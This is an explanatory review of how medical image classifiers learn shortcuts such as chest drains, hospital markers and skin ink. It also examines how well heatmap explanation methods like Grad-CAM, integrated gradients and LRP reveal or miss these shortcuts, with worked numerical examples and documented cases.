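# Using explanation methods to find shortcuts in medical AI: the evidence and its limits

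## What is spurious behaviour, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

Medical image classifiers are programs that learn to recognise a disease from labelled examples, such as chest X-rays marked "pneumonia" or skin photographs marked "melanoma". Developers test a classifier on images kept out of its training and count how often it gives the right label. A classifier can score well on this test for the wrong reason. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) note in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that rulers in one public collection of skin photographs tend to lie beside malignant lesions, so a classifier can identify cancer there fairly well by detecting rulers. Researchers call such behaviour spurious. They can look for it with explanation methods, which try to show what in an image a model's prediction depends on.

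A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but does not reflect the disease. A shortcut is a spuriously correlated feature that a model uses to make predictions. An artefact is a visible or invisible trace of the data collection process, such as a ruler, a text tag or a scanner's brightness.

A dataset can be full of spurious correlations that a given model ignores. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) caution in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* that even if an analyst can work out from a model's internal activations which hospital an image came from, this does not prove that the model uses the hospital to make its diagnosis. Better evidence comes from changing the suspected cue while leaving the clinical content alone, and checking whether the prediction changes.

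*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) divides spurious correlations into world-induced and sampling-induced. The link between chest drains and collapsed lungs is world-induced. Doctors everywhere treat a collapsed lung with a drain, so even a representative sample of patients will contain the link. A hospital's text tag is a sampling-induced example, since it predicts pneumonia only when a dataset pools images from hospitals with different pneumonia rates. Better sampling can weaken the link between the tag and pneumonia, but the link between drains and collapsed lungs will remain.

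Models pick up such links because training rewards only the right label. If a sharp-edged tube and a faint line at the edge of the lung both predict the label, the tube is easier to learn and may also predict it more reliably within that dataset.

### Rulers, brightness and pacemakers

Some artefacts are localised, such as a ruler, a sticking plaster or a text tag, and a person can draw a box round them. Others are diffuse. A scanner that produces slightly brighter images affects every pixel, as does a laboratory stain that gives tissue slides a stronger colour. No box can isolate these effects, which matters for any method that works by highlighting a region. Diffuse traces can also be strong. Phuntsho and colleagues cite a benchmark of 20 pathology models on 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres, in which several models grouped the patches more by centre than by biology.

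People cannot always see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists sex, age and race among the attributes that can act as unintended predictors in chest X-rays, mammograms and eye images, through signals not obvious to human readers.

Other features have a medical meaning of their own. In CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, pacemakers are more common in patients with an enlarged heart than in healthy ones. A doctor can learn something about a patient's heart from a pacemaker, but it is not the enlargement itself. The most studied case is the chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped between the lung and the chest wall in a pneumothorax (collapsed lung). A drain on an X-ray is good evidence that a doctor has already diagnosed the pneumothorax, so a model that relies on the drain is repeating that diagnosis.

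### Who decides that a correlation is spurious?

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is for, so no statistic computed from the images alone can settle it. A model meant to find new collapsed lungs should not rely on a drain, but a model that checks where a tube has ended up needs to look at it. Telling the difference takes clinical knowledge, which does not always give a clear answer. Phuntsho and colleagues point out that a scanner or a hospital may correlate both with meaningless artefacts and with how ill the patients are or how they were referred, so a model made to ignore the scanner may lose real information.

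Even experts can have trouble separating spurious features from real signs of disease. In *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist looked at visual explanations of a chest X-ray model and listed the confounders, meaning the outside factors that might mislead it. The list for heart insufficiency includes ECG cables, which are easy to accept as a confounder, but also an enlarged heart, which many doctors would regard as a sign of the condition. Pahde and colleagues note that when an automated search finds unusual reasoning on a few images, that reasoning may be medically valid but rarely applicable, so someone with clinical training has to check it.

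Researchers also disagree about what "spurious" means. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, due to chance or a third factor. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 machine-learning papers on the subject and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. The most common objection to a correlation, in 126 papers, was that it fails to generalise to new data. In 104 papers the objection was that the feature is irrelevant to the task, in 80 that using it does harm, and in 53 that a human would not use it. A paper could be counted under more than one objection.

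Formal definitions conflict too. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require that the spurious attribute be "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that a correlation can be perfect and still spurious. It defines a correlation between the target and a feature as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task as intended. This definition covers more cases, but it leaves whoever sets the task to decide which features are relevant.

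The drain shows why the choice matters. It predicts the label very well, the link generalises to any ward that treats its patients promptly, and a human reader would notice the tube and draw the same inference. Even the causal test does not clearly rule it out, since the collapsed lung led a doctor to insert the drain. The problem is how the model will be used, because the patients who most need a diagnosis have not been diagnosed yet and so have no drain. For a model meant to find disease, a workable test is to ask a clinician whether the feature would count as a sign of the disease in someone who has not been diagnosed. The drain clearly fails this test, but the pacemaker is harder to judge.

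### A model that scores 98% and misses every untreated patient

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them showing a collapsed lung. Nearly all the patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain, and almost none of the others do. Now suppose a model uses only the drain, labelling an X-ray "collapsed" when it detects one and "not collapsed" otherwise. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

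| Group | Images | Model's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 490 | collapsed | 490 (100%) |
| Collapsed lung, no drain | 10 | not collapsed | 0 (0%) |
| No collapsed lung, no drain | 490 | not collapsed | 490 (100%) |
| No collapsed lung, drain | 10 | collapsed | 0 (0%) |

On a test set with the same make-up, the model is right about 980 of 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 98%. It finds 490 of the 500 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 98%, and correctly clears 490 of the 500 other patients, a specificity of 98%. Its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one (counting ties as half), is also 0.98. Yet the model misses all ten patients with an untreated collapsed lung.

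Each row of the table is a group of cases that have the same label and either all have the shortcut feature or all lack it. Average-group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, here (100 + 0 + 100 + 0) / 4 = 50%, the same as random guessing. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four, here 0%.

Suppose a second model uses the lung itself and is right 90% of the time in every group, so its overall, average-group and worst-group accuracies are all 90%. A developer who compares the two models on overall accuracy will pick the drain reader, which scores eight points higher.

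Training has the same bias as the test. Ye and colleagues write the usual training objective as an average loss, in which each group counts in proportion to its frequency. The worst-group loss is instead the highest loss of any group. In the example, the two groups that the model gets wrong carry 2% of the weight between them, so reducing their losses does little to lower the average.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) used the term "hidden stratification" for the general problem, in which a large, easy subset dominates the overall score and conceals a small one where the model fails. They explained that the drain example is especially serious because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. Real models are less extreme than the invented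 one (theirs had an AUROC of 0.94 on collapsed lungs with drains and 0.77 on those without), but newer models still have the problem. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025), most of the large pretrained models did well on small collapsed lungs when a drain was present. Without the drain, every one of them did no better than guessing, at least when the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of the frozen model.

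### Why not just report the worst group?

Someone must first think of drains and then record which images contain one. CheXpert has no drain labels, so for *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), the researchers took labels that others had made for a subset, trained a second network to detect drains, and kept only its most confident predictions. They checked the detector on 60 images, where its AUROC was 0.84.

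Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, had the same problem with another public collection, NIH-CXR14. By their labels, 1,692 of the 2,665 test images with a collapsed lung showed a drain, as did 10,494 of the 22,931 without one, a much smaller imbalance than in the invented example. The model's AUROC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This gap of 0.028 is hard to interpret in either direction, because software had supplied the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and some were wrong. When the researchers looked at five images themselves, three marked "no drain" had one, though five images are too few to estimate an error rate.

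Accuracy measured on a small group is also imprecise. If a model gets nine of the ten untreated patients right, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy on such patients runs from about 55% to over 99%.

The usual remedy for over-optimistic tests is external validation, which means testing a model on data from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm that this was done in only 173 of the 705 studies they reviewed, about a quarter. External validation can also miss a shortcut because, as they note, separate hospitals may share scanners, image processing and referral habits. The drain reader would score 98% again at any other hospital that treats collapsed lungs as quickly as the first.

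An emergency department might instead test the model on 1,000 new patients, 50 of whom have a collapsed lung and none of whom has been treated yet. The model answers "not collapsed" every time, so its sensitivity falls to zero, but its accuracy is still 95%. External validation can therefore expose this shortcut if drains and disease are not linked in the same way at the new hospital and somebody checks more than overall accuracy. Even then, the test shows that the model fails without showing that the drain is the reason.

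### What explanation methods are for

Explanation methods start from the model instead of from a list of suspected groups. There are four main kinds:

- A heatmap, or attribution map, gives each part of an image a score that is meant to say how much that part contributed to the prediction.
- Concept vectors and other internal features are patterns in a model's activations that stand for something a person can name, such as "ruler present"; a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the activations as a few active features, is one way to find them.
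- A counterfactual image is a minimally altered, realistic version of an image that changes the model's prediction.
- Some models are readable by design, so that a person can follow the steps from image to answer without a separate tool.

People use these methods for three tasks, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. The first is confirming a suspected shortcut, for example by checking whether the model depends on drains. The second is discovering a shortcut that nobody suspected. The third is correcting the model so that it stops using the shortcut but still recognises the disease.

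An experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) illustrates the difference between confirming a suspected shortcut and discovering an unknown one. The researchers extracted 12,288 internal features from a chest X-ray model, kept the 120 that best separated collapsed lungs from the rest, and had a language model judge each one without any drain labels. They asked either whether the feature marked a tube, drain, catheter or line, or only whether it marked a cue that is not itself evidence of a collapsed lung. The first question names the shortcut, so a developer who can write it has already done the hardest part of the work. The second is closer to what a hospital could ask about a new model without knowing what might be wrong with it, although it still assumes that something is wrong. This situation is common because medical data have so many sources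 of shortcuts, and such inconsistent records, that tracking all of them is impractical, according to *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025).

Correcting a model to remove a shortcut can also remove medically valid features entangled with that shortcut, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. For instance, a model may represent the colours of a suspicious mole in much the same way as natural variation in skin tone, so suppressing its representation of skin tone would also remove some of the information it uses to detect melanoma.

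## Which real failures have been found, and what found them?

Researchers have documented how a handful of shortcuts in medical models were found. In most cases, someone already suspected the shortcut or tested the model on a different set of patients, and heatmaps were used later, if at all. The clearest exception is the oldest case, which involved no images. The main cases all date from before 2025, and newer studies have mostly found similar problems in newer models.

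### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers at several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset their AUROC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which scores each patient with a simple weighted sum. The researchers also tried a system that learns if-then rules, and one rule it learned was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

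According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there was effective. A model that used this pattern to decide who could go home might have denied them that care.

An ordinary test could not have exposed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set. For the same reason, there is no performance drop to report, since measuring one would have meant sending asthmatic patients home.

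An explanation did come first here, but it explained the rule-based system. The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, but they could not look inside it to check. They could have dealt with asthma, for instance by retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the network might have learned other patterns of the same kind, perhaps about pregnant women, that they would never see. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that error by changing one weight.

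They were right to worry. Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and fitted a readable model of this form:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y records whether the patient died, and g converts the predicted probability of death into a risk score. β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features. Because the terms are added together, a doctor can inspect each curve separately and redraw or delete it. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly above 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are harder to read.

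The curves showed the asthma pattern again, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) later added heart disease. Caruana suspected the same cause, since these patients probably reach a doctor sooner and get more aggressive treatment. Nobody noticed the chest pain and heart disease patterns in the 1990s because the rule-based system had produced no rules about either condition.

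Predicted risk was lower for patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory test that can point to kidney damage. This suggests that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look well.

### Models that recognise the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested whether chest X-ray models work at other hospitals. They used 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York and a network in Indiana. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

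The pneumonia rates explain much of the difference. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. After outside review, the researchers tried a rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and its AUROC was 0.861. At these rates, if you pick one sick and one healthy patient at random, the sick one comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH roughly three-quarters of the time, and recognising the hospital is enough to rank all of those pairs correctly.

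The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana is therefore misleading. When the researchers scored the same model on each training hospital separately, its AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The model ranked Indiana's patients about as well as patients within either training hospital, but it lost the advantage of telling the two hospitals apart. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

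A second experiment gives stronger evidence that the shortcut does harm. The researchers drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With equal rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With a rate of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The confidence intervals around the Indiana figures are wide, but the experiment varied only the link between hospital and disease.

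Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, which it did correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of this network highlighted the corners of the image, including a metal token that technicians place there to mark the patient's left or right side. But covering the token would have left most of the cues in place. When the researchers divided each image into 49 squares, nearly 36 of them on average were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% confidence.

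These heatmaps therefore show which cues a pneumonia model could use, but not that the model used the token. Bell and Wang lose this distinction when they describe the heatmaps as showing that the model had learned to detect the token instead of lung disease. Their retelling credits the heatmaps with a discovery that came from testing at a third hospital and varying the pneumonia rates.

The researchers found one cue by looking at the images. Another network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department, classifying all 6,254 test images correctly. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. Pneumonia was more common in inpatients than in emergency patients (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a model trained and used at one hospital could use the department as a shortcut to predict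 pneumonia.

Models that detect COVID-19 in X-rays had a similar problem. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another, so a model could get the label right by recognising the source. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) showed that such models seemed accurate on familiar data but did much worse at new hospitals. Heatmaps helped to identify particular cues, such as text markers at the edge of the image, and the researchers used image generators to examine them further. Explanations contributed more here than in the pneumonia study, though the make-up of the training data had already given reason to suspect a shortcut.

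### Matching the patients

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found a shortcut by choosing the test patients more carefully. About 3% of their 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai showed a fracture, and the image model's AUROC for fracture was 0.78. Networks trained on the same images also predicted all 19 patient and hospital variables the researchers tried, and identified the scanner model almost perfectly.

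Hospital variables alone, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, better than the image model did. Adding the image did not improve the prediction. The image model may therefore have been detecting only the circumstances in which doctors order X-rays for people with fractures, rather than the fractures themselves.

To find out, they took the 207 test images with a fracture and chose a similar number without one, matching the two sets more and more closely on the recorded variables. A model that detects the fracture should still separate the two sets.

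| Images without a fracture matched on | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these and hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the model did no better than guessing. A tester who matched only on age and sex, a common precaution, would have seen almost no change and approved the model. But matching does not show which variable matters most. Matching on symptoms incidentally evened out the fracture rates on the two busiest scanners, so part of the fall to 0.67 may already be due to the scanner.

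The model was also weak. Badgeley and colleagues wanted to train many models quickly, so they shrank each image to 299 by 299 pixels, reduced a ready-made network's output to ten numbers per image and trained on only 572 images with a fracture. This processing might remove the signs of a fine crack in the bone, which would leave the model with little to use except the shortcut.

In the same kind of test, a stronger hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.99 both with and without matching. That model first located the hip joint, then cropped the image around it and kept far more detail. This may have helped it avoid the shortcut, but its dataset had fewer variables to match on, so the test was easier to pass.

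A shortcut like this can mislead a doctor even when it still predicts fractures. A radiologist who knows that a patient has just fallen may treat the model's score as independent evidence, when the score already partly reflects the fall. In a simulation, combining the image score with patient data as if the two were independent gave an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together. That loss is small, but the simulation used a simple formula in place of a doctor.

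### Chest drains, from suspicion to measurement

Researchers suspected chest drains were a shortcut because of clinical knowledge, and Zech and colleagues warned about them as early as 2018. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the effect by testing the model separately on images with and without drains. It scored 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without. They needed labels for the drains and someone who knew why drains mattered, but they didn't need an explanation of the model.

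They made similar comparisons on other datasets, and not every gap was important. In one collection of bone X-rays, the model's performance varied with degenerative disease, but they judged this unlikely to matter because such disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) used a more automatic approach called slice discovery, in which an algorithm searches for groups of images on which a model does unusually badly. The researchers compared how common drains were in the worst and best groups, and combined the result with earlier work to propose that the model was using drains. They then found that, in two public collections, the model gave higher scores for a collapsed lung when a drain was present. This held for both men and women, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

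This is good supporting evidence, although patients with drains may differ from other patients in ways that also affect the score. It is weaker evidence that the search can discover an unknown shortcut, because the algorithm grouped the images but people who had read about drains worked out what the groups had in common. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* credits the same research with a less familiar example, in which models used ECG cables to predict atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

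Knowing about the drain has not made the problem go away: large pretrained models were still failing without it in 2025.

### A skin cancer device already on the market

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues tested a model approved as a medical device in Europe, unlike the research models described so far. They photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without the violet ink that surgeons use to mark the skin, and also cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

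| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 |
| Marked | 100% | 45.8% | 58 |
| Marked, then cropped | 100% | 97.2% | 3 |

Because the lesions were the same in each pair of photographs, the ink is by far the most likely reason for the 41 extra false alarms. This makes the experiment a more direct test than any other described here. Heatmaps also linked the false alarms to the blue markings, but the paired photographs were already strong evidence of that link.

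Winkler and colleagues suggested that the device may have reacted to ink because markings were more common around melanomas in its training images. This is plausible, but they did not establish it. The cropped photographs also produced fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, and ink cannot explain that difference because the unmarked photographs had none. Other features of the surrounding skin may have misled the device, or it may have worked better when the lesion filled more of the frame.

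After the product was approved, the researchers advised doctors to change how they use such devices by avoiding markings in the photographs.

There appears to be no published case of an explanation method alone stopping a medical AI product before release. The asthma case comes closest, since the team kept a neural network out of a planned clinical trial. But the network was not a product, the explanation came from a different model, and the team rejected the network largely because they could not explain it.

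### When nobody can see the cue

Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' race from several kinds of medical image. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* recounts that the models succeeded even though human experts could not see the signal. Heatmaps did not locate the cue. A heatmap can highlight part of an image, but somebody still has to recognise what is there, and nobody could name a feature of race to look for.

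The finding does not by itself show that a diagnostic model uses race. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* also describes tests in which clinical models encoded attributes such as age or sex, but their predictions were not always unfair as a result. But if race and diagnosis are linked in the training data, a model could use the link, and a person checking heatmaps one at a time would probably not notice.

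Differences between hospitals are also a problem in pathology. The 20-model benchmark cited by Phuntsho and colleagues is among the strongest recent evidence that large pretrained models encode which hospital an image came from, but encoding this information is not in itself a documented failure.

### The audits that nobody counts

Most published cases are successes, in which a team found that a model relied on a shortcut such as a ruler or a tube in the image. A team that studies many heatmaps and sees nothing odd usually has nothing to publish, and it cannot tell whether the model was sound or the method failed.

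Suppose 200 teams each audit a model with a hidden shortcut, 20 find it using heatmaps, and only those 20 publish. Readers will see 20 successes and no failures for a method that works one time in ten. These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown because nobody keeps a register of audits. Experiments with planted shortcuts avoid this problem because the researchers know how many shortcuts there are to find.

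The few known missed problems were found through luck or persistence. Caruana and colleagues found the chest pain and heart disease patterns only because they went back to old data with a better tool. Published reports of a model passing a check are also rare, and the one for the model by Gale and colleagues appeared in a study about another model's failure.

The selection also favours shortcuts that are easy to show in a figure, such as tubes, ink and metal tokens, over subtler ones, such as a faint difference between scanners. Badgeley and colleagues could match on hospital variables because they had Mount Sinai's own records. As they pointed out, the largest public collections of medical X-rays lacked this information, so an outside researcher using public data could not have run the same test.

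Some successes must also be missing from the published record, because a company that finds a shortcut during development can retrain its model and has little reason to tell anyone. The record could therefore make explanation methods look better or worse than they are. We can't calculate a success rate from these cases, but they do show what first raised suspicion each time.

| Case | Shortcut | What raised suspicion | Role of the explanation | In clinical use? |
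|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia deaths, Caruana and colleagues | Asthma as a sign of low risk | A rule in a readable model | Came first, but explained a different model from the one the team rejected | No, kept out of a planned trial |
| Pneumonia on X-rays, Zech and colleagues | Hospital of origin | Tests at a third hospital and unequal pneumonia rates | Heatmaps of a separate network showed which cues were available | No |
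| Hip fracture, Badgeley and colleagues | Scanner, patient and care variables | The team's earlier pneumonia study | None; matching exposed the shortcut | No |
| Melanoma, Winkler and colleagues | Ink on the skin | Researchers chose to test the ink | Heatmaps agreed with the paired photographs | Approved for the European market |
| Collapsed lung, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Chest drains | Clinical knowledge | None; separate scores exposed the gap | No |
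| COVID-19 on X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues | Source of the image | Positive and negative images from different sources | Helped to identify particular cues | No |
| Race, Gichoya and colleagues | None shown, but race is predictable | Researchers trained models to predict race | Did not locate the cue | No |

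## What does a heatmap show, and when does it mislead?

Heatmaps were at most secondary evidence for the failures described so far. To judge whether they could reveal more, it helps to know how they work. A heatmap displays scores as colours over the image. Methods differ in what the score measures, so two heatmaps of the same prediction can disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

### Four ways to calculate the scores

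The simplest heatmap uses the input gradient. Let S(x) be the score a model gives a diagnosis for image x, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ measures how fast the score changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter and all the others stay the same.

Because the gradient describes only slight changes, it can miss an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrated this problem, known as saturation, with a model that has one input:

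f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a slight change in x doesn't change the output. A gradient of 0 suggests that x doesn't matter, although x is the only input and moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a chest drain has already made a model as certain as it can be of a collapsed lung, the gradient at the drain could be close to zero.

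Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a solution. The method starts from a baseline image that stands for the absence of information, usually a black one, and gradually turns it into the real image, averaging the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the model, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). In the example, with a baseline of 0, the path covers every value from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2, and the score is (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1. The scores of all the inputs add up to the model's output for the image minus its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

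A pixel with the same value as the baseline gets a score of zero, however much the model depends on it, because the first bracket in the formula is zero. A collapsed lung shows up partly as a dark band of air between the lung and the chest wall, so a black baseline could hide some of the valid evidence for it.

Completeness also doesn't determine how to divide the credit among inputs. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline sets both to 0. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because only that one limits the output. The Shapley method, which averages each input's effect over every order of switching the inputs on, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. They also argued that a few reasonable axioms single out integrated gradients, but other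 researchers found counterexamples to that claim. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) offered new sets of axioms to replace the original ones. None of these axioms guarantees that the method will reveal a shortcut.

Grad-CAM is one of the most common methods in radiology. It scores regions instead of pixels, using the last convolutional layer of the network, where each "feature map" is a small grid that records how strongly the network detected one pattern at each place in the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, described the following steps:

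1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps A¹, A², and so on.
2. For each map Aᵏ, calculate the gradient of the diagnosis score y with respect to every cell, and average over the Z cells to get a weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Add up the maps using these weights, and set negative totals to zero: heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

The third step discards evidence against the diagnosis. The result is also coarse. In Selvaraju and colleagues' example networks, the grid had 14 × 14 cells. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell would be 2.5 cm across, which is wider than a chest drain. A highlighted cell could contain the drain, the edge of the lung or both.

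Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the model's output and shares it out backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a neuron k with relevance Rₖ gives each of its inputs i a share in proportion to what that input contributed:

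Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ × aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i and wᵢₖ is the strength of its connection to k. Suppose neuron k has a relevance of 2 and its two inputs contributed 3 and −1, which sum to 2. The first input receives 2 × 3/2 = 3 and the second receives 2 × (−1)/2 = −1, so the total relevance is still 2. Positive scores count as evidence for the diagnosis and negative scores as evidence against it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* displays positive scores in red and negative scores in blue on tissue slides.

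Bach and colleagues pointed out that keeping the total constant does not guarantee a unique or even a meaningful heatmap. The rule has several versions, including LRP-ε, which adds a small number to the denominator so that it never reaches zero, and LRP-αβ, which handles positive and negative contributions separately.

The choice of version affects how well the heatmap identifies important pixels. In *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016) replaced pixels with random colours, starting with those the heatmap ranked highest, and recorded how quickly the network's score fell. On 5,000 small photographs, the area under the resulting curve was 37.1 for the first version and 56.1 for the second. A lower figure means the heatmap found the important pixels sooner. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the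 score in this kind of test may fall only because the network has never seen such unnatural images.

### Important to the model but unrelated to the disease

Even an accurate heatmap can mark a feature that has no connection with the diagnosis. Suppose a model has two inputs:

x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = noise

Suppose a model receives two numbers from an X-ray: the brightness of a spot on the lung (x₁) and the brightness of an empty corner (x₂). The spot's brightness is a signal plus noise. The signal is +1 in patients with the disease and −1 in healthy ones, while the noise comes from the scanner's settings and has nothing to do with the disease. The corner contains only the same noise. The best model subtracts the corner from the spot, because x₁ − x₂ leaves exactly the signal.

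For a patient with the disease and a noise value of 3, x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3, and the gradients are 1 and −1. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 give scores of 4 and −3, which add up to the output of 1. The basic LRP rule gives the same scores. All three methods mark the corner as important, even though a person who saw only the corner could do no better than guess the diagnosis. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor.

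The heatmap correctly shows that the model uses the corner. In a healthy patient with the same noise, blacking out the corner would change the output from −1 to 2, and the diagnosis from healthy to diseased, so this test would appear to confirm the heatmap. But concluding that the corner is a shortcut would be a mistake, and retraining the model to ignore it would make the model worse.

A developer can tell a shortcut from a suppressor by checking whether the feature predicts the label by itself. A ruler that appears mostly beside melanomas does, but the corner in this example doesn't. A model that relies on a suppressor can still fail at a hospital that crops its images differently, but this is a different problem, because the model isn't using the corner as a sign of disease.

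### Does the heatmap depend on what the model learned?

In the best-known test of heatmaps, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and recalculated the heatmaps each time. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should look different from the trained network's. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise its training images instead of learning what distinguishes the classes.

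The input gradient and Grad-CAM changed as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed in the first test. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using any model. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the randomising began, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the heatmap. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are random.

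Two papers qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the randomisation and found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified did respond to it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. It used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained different models to name one or the other. With these images, even guided backpropagation passed the check, and the heatmaps highlighted the object that decided the label.

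Passing such a test is a minimum requirement. It shows that a heatmap depends on the model's weights, but it doesn't show that a person could use the heatmap to tell whether the model uses a shortcut.

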